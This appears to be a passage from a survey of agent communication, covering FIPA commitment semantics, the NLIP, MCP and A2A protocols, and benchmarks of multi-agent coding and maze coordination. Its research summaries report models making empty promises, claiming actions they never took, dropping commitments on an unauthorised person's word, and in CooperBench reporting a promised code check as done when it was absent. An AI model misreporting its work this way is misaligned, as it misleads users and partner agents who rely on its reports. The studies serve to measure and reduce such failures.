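Singh's alternative is closer to Austin's emphasis on convention. Someone who makes the winning bid at Sotheby's owes the money whether or not they meant to pay. In the same way, a message can create a public commitment whatever is going on inside the program that sent it. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2011), in *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, define a commitment as a relation in which a debtor owes it to a creditor to bring about a result if a condition holds. We can write this as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). A hotel booking then works as follows:

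- The hotel's agent offers a room for $90, which creates C(hotel, traveller, traveller pays $90, hotel provides room).
- The traveller pays, and the hotel now owes the room unconditionally.
- If the hotel provides the room, it discharges the commitment. If it doesn't, it violates the commitment.

Anyone who has the messages and the payment record, and knows whether the traveller got a room, can tell whether the hotel kept its commitment. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) defined a library of performatives by their effects on commitments, with a syntax compatible with FIPA's. Developers could therefore keep FIPA's labels and replace only their definitions.

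Chopra and eight colleagues had quite different approaches, but they agreed that the meaning of messages in open systems must rest on social concepts rather than mental ones. One problem they identified with commitments is that messages can cross in transit, so a customer may conclude that a merchant owes it goods while the merchant, having seen different messages, concludes that it owes nothing. Two of the nine, Jones and Artikis, doubted that commitments were enough on their own. Singh suggested that researchers stop trying to design a general-purpose language, because meaning depends on context and each community of users will have its own conventions.

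### Why FIPA never caught on

FIPA never won the commercial support it hoped for. The Swiss organisation dissolved in 2005, and a committee of the engineering association IEEE took its place. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), progress on communication standards stagnated between 2010 and 2020.

Labrou, Finin and Peng, in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, complained that arguments about semantics had crowded out practical issues. Developers also needed ways for agents to register, find and authenticate one another, which a logic of belief didn't provide. The only performative that FIPA's library requires an agent to implement is "not-understood", so two compliant agents might have no other performative in common.

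Agents that shared more performatives still needed a common ontology, and someone had to write one for each line of business. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) concludes that FIPA identified the problem of shared vocabulary but didn't solve it. The lack of a shared vocabulary was probably the biggest commercial obstacle, though it is hard to be sure because FIPA had other problems at the same time. If two companies have to agree on every term in advance, they might as well agree on an ordinary programming interface, which doesn't require a theory of speech acts.

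### What language models changed

A language model can interpret a request for "a quiet double near the Forbidden City, two nights from the 14th" without an agreed ontology. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), software can read and verify a FIPA message, but natural language can convey nuance, context and social cues that a formal language can't.

Natural language also brings back ambiguity. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* gives an example message in the style of A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents. The message is labeled "request" and names the task "book_flight", so any agent that knows the protocol can parse it. But part of the content is in ordinary language, and the protocol has no guaranteed way to settle what that part means, so the receiving model has to interpret it as best it can.

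*CBCL* cites a more general argument for formal languages. Many internal states of a model can produce the same sentence, so a model loses information whenever it puts its state into words, and the losses build up over a conversation. This doesn't seem like a strong argument, since a formal message usually leaves out even more of the sender's state. A better argument is that a formal message makes clear what the receiver is supposed to act on.

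Natural language doesn't label promises. "I'll look into the hotel" could be a commitment, a prediction or a polite way to end the conversation. One response is to bring back explicit labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists eight performatives for language-model agents, based on FIPA's: inform, request, propose, accept, reject, query, confirm and failure. Like FIPA's, the list has no label for a promise and defines "inform" by what the sender believes, so Singh's objection still applies. *CBCL* proposes a formal language that agents can extend with new dialects, subject to automatic safety checks. An agent that installs a dialect publicly binds itself to its definition.

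Philosophers also disagree about whether language models can perform speech acts. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites arguments that they can't, and others that they may be capable only of assertions. This disagreement matters less on the commitment account. If a hotel's agent confirms a room, the traveller needs to know whether the hotel itself is bound, and that depends on the rules for agents that act on a company's behalf.

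### An envelope for plain language

The standards body Ecma International has taken a different approach with its Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), which leaves meaning almost entirely to the receiver. Work on NLIP began in March 2024 in an open-source consortium, according to Ecma International. Ecma published five standards and a technical report on 10 December 2025. Ecma International (2025) described NLIP as a universal "envelope protocol" to replace hard-coded programming interfaces.

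Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), the main standard, requires three fields in every message. The content field holds the message itself, and the format and subformat fields identify the type of content, such as English text, computer code, an image or a location. Every compliant system must be able to process English text. A message can also carry tokens that identify a conversation or prove who sent the message, and an agent that receives another agent's token must return it unchanged.

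NLIP therefore has fields like FIPA's for the form of the content and for tracking a conversation, but none like the performative or the ontology. The only message type with a fixed meaning is "control", which is for matters such as configuration. The standard leaves the interpretation of every other message to the receiver. For example, a promise to hold a room and a remark that rooms are scarce could differ only in their text.

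*Building Safer and Interoperable AI Systems*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, conjectures that agents will need a shared syntax and semantics to make agreements, commit to work and report results, because people so often misunderstand natural language. In its example, someone asks for a glass of water and gets a flyswatter. The column suggests a controlled vocabulary and a way for agents to confirm what they mean, but offers no test of whether these would help.

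### Whether the older work is obsolete

Two papers from October 2026, by largely the same team, provide some evidence. Both test how language models handle promises, using definitions from the older literature.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied promises that an agent can't keep, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. They gave models 293 requests that invited such promises. Four small open models, with no tools and no information about their own limits, failed in 45.9% of responses by making an empty promise or claiming to have done something they hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, largely because it declined or asked questions. But even when given the right tool, all five models sometimes made the promise without calling it. Over half of the requests came from the researchers' own templates because real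 chat logs contained almost none, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in practice.

To detect empty promises, Tang and colleagues compared what the agent said with the tools it had and the tools it called. This doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs. Running the check during conversations and rewriting the replies it flagged removed more failures and led to fewer unnecessary refusals than instructing the model to use its tools or say no.

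Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested how agents respond when someone cancels a promise. In a simulated office chat, an agent might promise Alice that it will book a meeting room once the agenda is final. Following Singh, the researchers held that only Alice, or someone authorised by her or by the operator's policy, can release the agent. When the person who had received the promise cancelled it directly, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69% of runs. Larger models tended to make the opposite mistake. When an unauthorised colleague told them not to bother, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. They were probably not always obeying the colleague, since they also dropped 31% and 17% of promises that nobody had cancelled.

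In one case a model replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", and then booked the room a few turns later, so vocabulary wasn't the problem. Adding a paragraph of plain English about who may cancel raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50% to 81%. GPT-6 Luna reached only 49% with that paragraph, but 83% when it also kept a ledger of its commitments. Of the five models tested with the ledger, four no longer carried out promises after a valid cancellation.

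Language models seem to have made much of the work on shared vocabularies unnecessary, but not the work on commitments. Better models may need less help with commitments, since GPT-6.1 Sol never carried out a cancelled promise even without a ledger. However, the paragraph that improved its accuracy was essentially Singh's rule in plain English. Keeping promises to other agents is also harder than passing this test, as the broken promises in CooperBench show. Some teams of agents now put their agreements into shared, structured records called artifacts.

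Each ledger that Wei and colleagues tested belonged to a single agent. If a hotel's agent and a traveller's agent each kept one, the two ledgers could disagree whenever messages crossed in transit, as Chopra and colleagues warned. The agents could use NLIP to send each other their entries as structured data, but the standard doesn't require this or define what an entry means.

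## How an agent finds another agent and hands it a task

The two main protocols for agents in late 2026 are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, and Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google. MCP connects an agent to tools and data. A2A is for delegation, in which one agent passes another a task and some of the authority to carry it out. Both protocols specify the format and order of messages but leave most of the meaning to plain language. Neither has anything like FIPA's logic of belief.

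### How an agent calls a tool

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, such as a weather service or a hotel's room search. A client is the part of the harness that contacts the server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which is part of the official specification, the client first asks the server what tools it has. The description of a tool can contain:

- a name, such as `get_weather`
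- a plain-language description of what the tool does
- an input schema, which lists the details the tool needs, their types, and which ones are compulsory
- an output schema, which fixes the form of the result
- annotations about how the tool behaves
- a title and icons for display to people

The model chooses a tool mostly by its plain-language description, which the harness puts into the model's context. The client then sends the server the tool's name and inputs, such as `get_weather` with the location "Beijing", and the server returns text, an image or structured data.

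A model can fix some failed calls more easily than others. If the request was malformed or the tool doesn't exist, the model probably can't fix the problem. But if a flight search returns "Invalid departure date: must be in the future", the model can pick another date and try again, so the specification recommends that clients pass this kind of error on to the model.

Whoever runs a server also writes its tool descriptions. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. It also recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

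### What the 2026 specification changed

Before July 2026, a client that used the Model Context Protocol to call a tool over the web usually had to open a session first. The server issued a session ID, and every later request had to include that ID and reach a copy of the server that had access to the session. The protocol's 28 July 2026 version removed the opening exchange and the session. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) described this as one of the changes developers had requested most, because it makes busy servers easier to run.

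If a server needs to keep information between calls, it now gives the model a label to pass back. For example, a shop's `create_basket` tool might return the label `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model includes whenever it calls `add_item`. In its release candidate notes, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported that this often works better than a hidden session, because the label is visible to the model, which can use it with several tools. The drawback is that the label sits in the agent's context, so if the harness summarises a long conversation and leaves the label out, the agent loses access to the basket.

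The new version also changed how a server requests a missing detail or a confirmation partway through a call. Servers used to send such questions over a connection that stayed open. Now the server replies with `input_required` and its questions, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. A server may send questions only while handling a request from the client, so users don't get unprompted questions.

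MCP has also changed how it handles long jobs. With its redesigned Tasks extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server can answer a call by returning a label for a job in progress, and the client then checks on the job from time to time. This makes MCP more like A2A than it used to be.

### How an agent finds another agent

An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes it to potential clients. The required fields, listed in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, include a name, a description, a version and an ordered list of interfaces, which give the addresses and technical formats that clients can use. The card also describes how clients must prove who they are and which skills the agent offers. A hotel's card might list a skill called "Reserve a room", with sample requests such as "Book a twin room for Friday night".

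*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the card is stored by default at a fixed place on the agent's web domain, in a file named `agent-card.json`. If the trip's main agent has the hotel's domain, it can fetch the card without help from anyone at the hotel. If it has no record of the hotel, the A2A Protocol documentation suggests using a registry, a searchable catalogue of cards. Alternatively, a developer can put a card directly into the client's settings.

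As of November 2026, A2A still didn't define how to search a registry, according to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026). An agent comparing hotels across several registries might need custom code for each registry. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft for a possible internet standard, distinguishes discovery before a task begins from discovery during the task, when the agent identifies a need. Registries seem most useful during a task, since a developer can't list in advance every agent that a trip might require.

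In the summer of 2026, authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face launched a separate protocol for this purpose, Agentic Resource Discovery. Branscombe (2026) points out in *The protocol proliferation problem* that whoever controls how agents find services also influences which services they find. In the contract net, a contractor only had to listen for announcements, but an A2A client reads the cards it can find and picks one, so a place in a popular registry could be very valuable to a hotel.

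### One hotel booking through A2A

Suppose the main agent has found the hotel's card. It checks that the hotel's agent can reserve rooms, picks the first interface on the list that it can use, and logs in by a method that the card accepts. It then calls an operation named SendMessage, with data like this:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Book a quiet double for two nights from 14 December, up to $100 a night."}
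    ]
  }
}
```

In A2A, "user" means whichever side is the client, so either a person or an agent may have written a message with that role. The parts can hold text, files or structured data. The first message has no task ID because the hotel's agent creates the ID, and only if it decides that the request needs a task. It can answer a simple question, such as whether the hotel has a lift, with a single message that ends the exchange.

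A booking takes longer, so the hotel's agent opens a task. The task is always in one of these states:

| State | What it means for the booking | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The hotel's agent has received the request | Work can begin |
| Working | It is looking for a room | Work continues |
| Input required | It needs more information | The task waits for an answer |
| Authentication required | It needs a login or other credential | The task waits for the credential |
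| Completed | It reports that it has booked the room | Nothing, the task is over |
| Failed | It tried and couldn't finish | Nothing, the task is over |
| Canceled | The task stopped before it was finished | Nothing, the task is over |
| Rejected | It can't or won't do the job | Nothing, the task is over |

(Ghumare counts nine states, but the ninth is a technical placeholder for "unspecified".)

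The hotel's agent finds that its quiet rooms are in a wing without a lift, so it pauses the task and asks:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-7",
    "contextId": "ctx-3",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "msg-2",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [
          {"text": "The quiet rooms are on the third floor and there is no lift. Is that all right?"}
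        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

A traveller with a bad knee would say no, but may never have told the main agent about the knee. The agent should pass the question on to the traveller, but A2A can't make it do that, because a guessed "yes" would be an equally valid message.

If the traveller says a lift is essential, the main agent sends a second message with the task ID `task-7`, so that the hotel's agent can link it to the right job. The context ID, `ctx-3`, groups related tasks and messages into one conversation. A client may send either ID or both, but Google Cloud's *REST Resource* specifies that if it sends both, they have to match.

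The hotel's agent resumes the task and finds a room at the back of the main building for $95. If it needs the traveller to log in to a loyalty account, it can pause again in the state "authentication required", and the client obtains the credential outside the protocol. Finally, it marks the task as completed and attaches an artifact, A2A's name for whatever a task produces. Here that would be a confirmation with the reservation number, the price and the cancellation deadline.

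By default, SendMessage doesn't return anything until the task ends or pauses. That is fine if the booking takes five seconds. If it takes twenty minutes, because a clerk has to approve it, the connection may well time out. The client can instead ask for an immediate reply and follow the task in one of three ways:

- It can poll, which means asking for the task's state every so often. This works almost anywhere but wastes requests.
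- It can keep a connection open and receive updates as they happen, if the hotel's agent supports this.
- It can register an address to which the hotel's agent sends updates, also if the agent supports it. The client doesn't need to stay connected, but it should expect some updates to arrive twice.

Version 1.0 also added a way to list existing tasks. Before that, a client that lost its task IDs also lost track of the work, according to the second part of Ghumare's guide, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*. Being able to list tasks is a useful safeguard for an agent whose context can lose details.

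Suppose the traveller later wants a third night. According to the A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, a finished task can't restart, so the main agent has to open a new one. It can use the same context ID and refer to `task-7`, so the hotel's agent can probably work out which booking to extend.

### Calling a tool or delegating

The hotel could also have offered a room search through MCP. Its server would return a list of rooms with prices and floors, and the main agent would decide which rooms counted as quiet. In the A2A booking, the hotel's agent made that decision.

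Eon, a cloud data company, divides its work between MCP and A2A on this basis. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, one of its engineers explains that an MCP server returns rows of data, which the caller then interprets. With A2A, the answering agent also chooses which tables to combine and how to define the quantity requested.

A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the client doesn't see its tools, memory or plans. The hotel can keep its pricing rules private and change its procedures without warning anybody. But the client can check only the result, not how the hotel's agent produced it.

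A tool call therefore suits jobs where the caller knows exactly which operation it wants and can judge the result, such as converting a price into dollars or paying an amount the traveller has approved. Delegation suits jobs that need knowledge or access the caller doesn't have and can't easily get. Rao Surapaneni, who works on A2A at Google Cloud, makes a similar distinction in The Information's *Panel Recap*. He thinks MCP works well for a single developer or department with full access to the data and tools, and that A2A is for work that crosses organisational boundaries.

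Eon's assistant shows where the boundary falls in practice. It answers questions about a company's cloud systems, sales and customer support by sending them to specialist agents. About twenty of these agents run inside the same service, and an ordinary function call is enough to reach them. Eon needed something more in three cases:

- One agent holds credentials for live systems that the assistant shouldn't have.
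- Another manages the definitions behind Eon's data, and its developers update it on a different schedule.
- Customers may want to plug in agents that their own teams have built, with code that Eon will never see.

Eon's engineers could have written a custom connection for each of the first two, but not for a customer's agent that didn't exist yet, so they needed a set of rules that both sides would already know. This seems like the best argument for A2A. It also applies to hotels, since a traveller's agent can't have a custom connection to every hotel in Beijing.

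Since July 2026, the choice between protocols has depended less on their technical capabilities, because an MCP tool can now pause to ask a question and, with the Tasks extension, run for hours. A hotel could offer `book_room` as an MCP tool and put an agent behind it, and the main agent might not be able to detect it. The main agent would lose mainly the agent card and the shared set of task states, so the hotel's tool description would have to explain how the booking works.

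### What the protocols leave open

A2A has strict rules about some of the claims on an agent's card. For instance, if a card doesn't offer updates by push notification, a request for them must return a specific error. But A2A has no comparable check on whether the agent is competent at the skills it lists. Ghumare compares the sample requests on a card to product copy, because other agents read them when choosing where to send work. Eon's assistant uses the text of each card this way, so an agent's description of itself affects how much work it gets.

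The card's main fields don't record how often the agent succeeds. A hotel whose agent gets half of its bookings wrong can publish the same card as a hotel whose agent never makes a mistake. Clients could keep their own records of past tasks, but a client dealing with a hotel for the first time would have none. Registries could also publish ratings, though hotels would have an incentive to manipulate them.

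Two agents may use the same word to mean different things. The hotel's agent may consider a room quiet because it faces away from the road, even though it is next to the lift. The problem can be just as bad inside one company. At Eon, the meaning of "active customer" can vary between teams and regions, so the right answer depends on who is asking. A2A has no dedicated place for the user's identity, so Eon put it in the context ID. This works only because Eon controls both the client and the server. The specification advises clients not to invent their own context IDs unless they know how the server will treat them.

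FIPA's designers tried to solve this problem with shared ontologies. Language models can start work without one, but misunderstandings are then harder to notice. A FIPA agent that didn't recognize a term could reply "not-understood", whereas a language model will usually pick an interpretation and carry on, and the task will be marked as completed whether or not that interpretation was right.

*Who answers for a bad result.* A2A meets part of Singh's objection to FIPA, since anyone with a record of the messages can tell whether an agent broke the protocol's rules, for example by restarting a finished task. But the task states only track progress and create no commitments. If the hotel's agent marks the booking as completed but no room exists, the protocol doesn't settle whether the hotel owes the traveller a room, or whether the fault lies with the hotel, the company that built its agent,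 or whoever runs the main agent.

Opacity makes this worse, because the client can't see from the task whether the hotel's agent has passed the booking on to another agent. Eon had a milder version of this problem. If its assistant reports that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week, a colleague can't check that number without knowing where it came from. Eon called this the biggest gap it had found in A2A and wrote its own extension to send the origin of the data along with the answer.

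MCP and A2A also leave permissions to the companies that use them, which have to decide which agents may talk to each other and what each may access. In CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), the security executive Kevin Paige compares the two protocols to dial tones, which connect a call without determining who has the right to make it.

### Adoption and doubts

A2A gained backers quickly. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. In August, IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into it. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026. In August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation's main backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). By October it had 305 members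 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

The number of organisations behind A2A itself is less informative. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported more than 150 in April, and the A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) gave the same round number in August. The figure counts organisations that support the standard, which may mean little more than endorsing it publicly. A better sign for A2A is that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all built support for it into their cloud platforms. FIPA also had well-known backers, but its members never delivered built-in support on anything like that scale.

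Measures of actual use are much less encouraging. In November 2026, Rijo reported that only 5 of 22 AI firms used A2A. Twenty-two firms is a small group, and A2A isn't only for AI firms. Its backers point to business software companies such as SAP and Salesforce, and to production use in supply chains and finance. Still, AI firms are best placed to adopt an agent protocol early, so 5 of 22 is a poor result.

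MCP also leads A2A in downloads. The personal site veda.ng counted 328 million downloads of MCP's Python package and 14 million of A2A's. The site notes that automated systems account for many downloads, and that some developers get MCP's package only because other software includes it. This probably inflates MCP's lead, but it is unlikely to explain all of a gap of more than twenty to one. There is also some evidence that MCP is used in practice. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, told the Model Context Protocol project that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries it receives each month.

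Even developers who choose A2A can end up using different versions of it. The official JavaScript software for version 1.0 came out four months after the specification was final, and Eon was still using version 0.3 in late August. An agent that supports only version 1.0 will refuse a client that uses 0.3. The agent can avoid this by listing both versions on its card, so A2A at least has a way to avoid splitting into incompatible dialects as KQML did.

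The merger with IBM's protocol hasn't ended the competition either. Branscombe lists several other competitors, including AGNTCY (started by Cisco), the Agent Network Protocol, and a proposal to move agents off the web's standard transport protocol. Three different protocols have been abbreviated as ACP. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described the situation to Branscombe as a "land grab", and Edwards (2026) used the same phrase in December in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*.

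But rival protocols may threaten A2A less than many developers' lack of need for an agent at the other end. Eon reached most of its specialists with function calls. IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, has built model agents for buying and selling advertisements. According to Rijo, these mainly use MCP, and use A2A for conversational queries. If most agents today work inside one company, with tools that the company controls, you would expect low use of A2A even if the protocol is good. The number of tasks that agents hand to other companies' agents would be a fairer measure of A2A than downloads, since a function call isn't enough for those tasks.

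## Why capable agents often fail when they work together

A2A can get a task to an agent that is good at it, but it can't ensure that two good agents produce work that fits together. Researchers separate skill at a task from skill at working with a partner by giving the same job to one agent and to a pair. They often use programming jobs because automatic tests can check whether the finished program works.

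### Two agents, one program

The best-known experiment of this kind dates from January 2026. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, set 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries in four programming languages. Each task consists of two features to add to the same program, one for each agent. In the paper's opening example, one agent changes how a program handles images when it saves them, and the other adds backups to the same saving process. A run goes like this:

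1. Each agent receives a description of its own feature and its own copy of the program. It can't see its partner's description or its partner's copy.
2. The agents work at the same time and can take up to 100 actions each. Either can send a plain-language message at any point, and the message enters the partner's context at the partner's next step.
3. When both have finished, Git, the software that programmers use to track and combine changes, tries to merge their work. If the merge fails, a small language model tries to fix trivial clashes such as different indentation. If the changes still clash, the pair fails.
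4. The researchers run the tests for both features on the merged program. The pair succeeds only if both sets of tests pass.

The features overlap on purpose. In 77.3% of the tasks, the researchers' own solutions to the two features would conflict if merged unchanged. But every task is meant to be solvable, and for each group of features the researchers also wrote one combined solution that passes all the tests.

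Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent building both features. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. A single agent should have some advantage because it has both descriptions, as Tran and Kiela's argument implies, but the size of the gap is surprising. In the October 2026 revision, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone.

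In a smaller test with 46 evidently easier tasks, the success rate fell as agents were added, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brings an extra feature, some of this drop could come simply from having more to get right. If two independent features both work 68.6% of the time, you would expect three to all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are well below that, so the agents probably also interfered with each other's work.

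### What the messages achieved

The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, divided about equally among plans, questions and progress updates. Yet removing the message channel didn't significantly change the success rate for any of the five models tested.

Messages did reduce the number of clashing edits for four of the five models. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, the pair's edits clashed 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Pairs that avoided clashes also mentioned specific line numbers more often (32.6 times per run, against 22.5) and sent about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 for pairs that clashed. This doesn't show that questions do harm, since agents that are already in trouble probably ask more of them. The benefit of an early plan is more convincing, because it was significant at seven of eight difficulty levels.

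Khatua and colleagues explain why fewer clashes did not lead to more successes by distinguishing agreement on where to edit from agreement on what to build. Two agents can agree on where to edit in one message. If agent A says it will edit lines 72 to 80, agent B can avoid those lines without understanding A's design, and Git will detect any overlap.

Agreeing on what to build is much harder. Each agent has to know which names, values and behaviour the other's code will rely on, and the other agent may not have decided these yet. Git can't detect disagreements about them, and in CooperBench the tests for the combined program run only after both agents have stopped. One pair agreed on which lines each would edit but still failed, because neither agent had mentioned the parameter values its code would use. The agents planning the Beijing trip could make the same mistake if they agreed who would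 book the flight and who would book the hotel but never mentioned the landing time.

Newer models have this problem too. In May 2026, the CooperBench project published results for two-agent teams running GPT-5.5. In one set of 50 runs, the two agents' code merged without conflicts 40 times, but 22 of the merged programs failed the tests. In some of the failed programs, both agents had written the same helper function in different ways.

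*AsynCodeBench* (September 2026), a benchmark that tracks dependencies between agents' work as it progresses, found that ordinary task scores can hide coordination failures that the agents never resolved.

### Ignored plans, broken promises and silence

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each one a main cause.

In 42% of these failures, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as if it hadn't. In one run, agent A announced that it would edit a file and call a function that B was writing. B told A where it would insert its code. A then wrote its part as if B's code wouldn't exist, and the merge failed. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) gives a clearer example from the same project. Agent A warned B that copying A's section into B's version would make the two versions clash. B replied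 that it would add the complete section, including A's part, and did so.

A further 32% of the failures were broken commitments. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at the start of a function, at lines 100 to 104, and later reported that it had done so. After the merge the check wasn't there, and its partner had already written code that relied on it. A ledger of commitments, like the ones Wei and colleagues tested, might have reminded the first agent of its promise. But it wouldn't have helped the second agent, which had no way to look at its partner's code.

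The remaining 26% were failures to share information or to answer. In one run, A needed a decision before it could go on, so it asked which of two approaches B would prefer. B never replied, and each agent continued with its own assumptions.

These percentages come from 21, 16 and 13 runs, too few to be sure that ignoring a partner is more common than breaking a promise. Assigning each failure a single cause also takes judgement. When an agent's partner ignored its plan, you could argue that the agent should have asked for confirmation, which would make the failure one of communication.

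Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't check, which makes sense when a user might be trying to mislead them. But an agent that can't see its partner's code has to rely on such claims. This is only a hypothesis, and the broken commitments are some evidence against it, since the agent that relied on the missing check had trusted its partner too much. Giving partners something they can check, such as pasted code, would help whether agents trust too little or too much.

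A few pairs coordinated well without being told how. Some divided up the roles, and both agents explicitly confirmed the division, because a partner can easily miss a one-sided announcement. Others split a file into blocks of lines, each of which only one agent could edit. In the most impressive cases, one agent proposed alternative plans that each spelled out what both agents would do, and its partner only had to pick one. All of this was rare, and rewriting the prompts to encourage better coordination helped only slightly.

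### Half a maze each

CooperBench leaves one thing unclear. Its single agent gets both descriptions in full, so you can't tell whether pairs suffer because the information arrives in separate pieces or because the agents are bad at exchanging it. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, separated these two possibilities with mazes. They tested 32 models, mostly from 2025, on 6-by-6 grids in three conditions:

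- One agent gets the whole map.
- One agent gets two copies of the map. Each copy has about half the squares hidden, but together they show everything.
- Two copies of the same model get one of these incomplete maps each. They have up to 50 turns of conversation to find a route, and they must agree on every move.

A run's score is (a − b) / a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance from the agents' last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route has eight steps and the agents stop two steps short of the goal, they score 0.75.

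Half the models solved nearly every maze when they had the whole map. About a third did significantly worse with two incomplete copies, but nearly all did significantly worse when they worked in pairs. Performance dropped most for small models trained to imitate larger ones. For example, it dropped much more for GPT-5 nano than for GPT-5.

*The Collaboration Tax* (August 2026) made the same kind of comparison with 11 models. A single agent that received both partial views kept 93% to 99% of the score it got with the full problem, so dividing the information lowered scores only slightly by itself. When two agents had to combine the views by talking, coordination accounted for 80% to 86% of the total loss.

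In one of the maze conversations, two Grok 3 agents described their maps using coordinates. The first gave the row before the column without saying so, and the second read the column as coming first. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same either way, so neither agent noticed the mismatch. When the second agent reported a wall at (1,2), the first agreed that there must be one, even though its own map showed a clear path there.

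FIPA's designers would have defined the coordinates in a shared ontology. The agents could also have defined them in one sentence, and stronger models often did. OpenAI's o3 began by stating that row 0, column 0 was the top left corner, listing what it knew about every square, and asking about particular gaps in its map. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini began by suggesting that both agents describe what they could see near the start.

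It also mattered who spoke first:

| First to speak | Second to speak | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 |

When the weaker model started, o3 tended to copy its style, planning one move at a time and no longer trying to establish the whole map. Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the opening message before replacing it with a second copy of the weaker model. This improved scores substantially, although o3 had seen only half the maze and couldn't have worked out the route by itself. The longer the two weak models had been talking before o3 joined, the less it helped.

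A maze is much simpler than a programming job, and Davidson and colleagues expect the gap to be larger in real work. That seems plausible, but it's a conjecture. Real jobs also have conventions that a maze lacks, such as existing code that both agents can imitate.

### Is it the model, the isolation or the set-up?

The original CooperBench scores come from 2025 models, and newer models have overtaken them all. The project's May 2026 runs with GPT-5.5 help to show what a better model changes and what a better arrangement changes. CooperBench (2026) covers the full set of tasks, and the comparison published three days later covers a sample of 50:

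| Arrangement (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | Sample of 50 | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with messages only | 27% | – |
| One agent | 51% | 56% |
| Two agents with a shared Git repository | 56% | 51% |
| A lead and a member, with shared files and a task list | 62% | 61% |

With messages only, GPT-5.5 pairs succeeded about half as often as one agent, just as GPT-5 pairs had. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported the same ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 in September. One agent completed 26 of 47 tasks, and two agents that split the features completed 13. So a newer model doesn't seem to close the gap by itself.

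Sharing code closed most of the gap. The sample is too small to rank a single agent against a pair with shared Git, because CooperBench puts the noise at about 7 percentage points either way. On the full set of tasks, the pair was 5 points behind the single agent. Shared files also explain much of the gain from adding a team leader. When CooperBench removed those files, the led teams completed only 15 of the 50 tasks, fewer than a single agent.

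Having the agents take turns can also avoid the problem. In June, CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) counted cases where a single GPT-5.5 agent got a feature right and a team then broke it. This happened in 7 of 28 tasks when the agents worked in parallel and merged their code at the end, and in none of the 28 when the second agent started from the first one's finished code. The sample is small, and taking turns gives up the time a team might have saved.

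The clearest recent evidence on isolation is *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (November 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.8 agents on 50 pairs of tasks chosen to conflict. When agents worked in parallel and had the tests for their own part, they passed those tests 98% of the time, but the merged program passed only 38% of the time. Another arrangement with the same tests produced a correct combined program 98% of the time, so the conflicts could be resolved. When agents worked one after the other, their own parts passed less often (64% to 80%), but the combined program passed more often (50% to 54%). The drop from the separate parts to the combined program would presumably be much smaller for tasks that don't conflict.

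The same model can look like a good or a bad partner depending on its harness, the software around it. GPT-5.5 pairs with shared Git scored 56% on the sample of 50 in Codex, but only 42% in a simpler harness called mini-SWE-agent. A single agent did slightly better in mini-SWE-agent than in Codex. Two people who each tested only one harness could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether a second agent helps.

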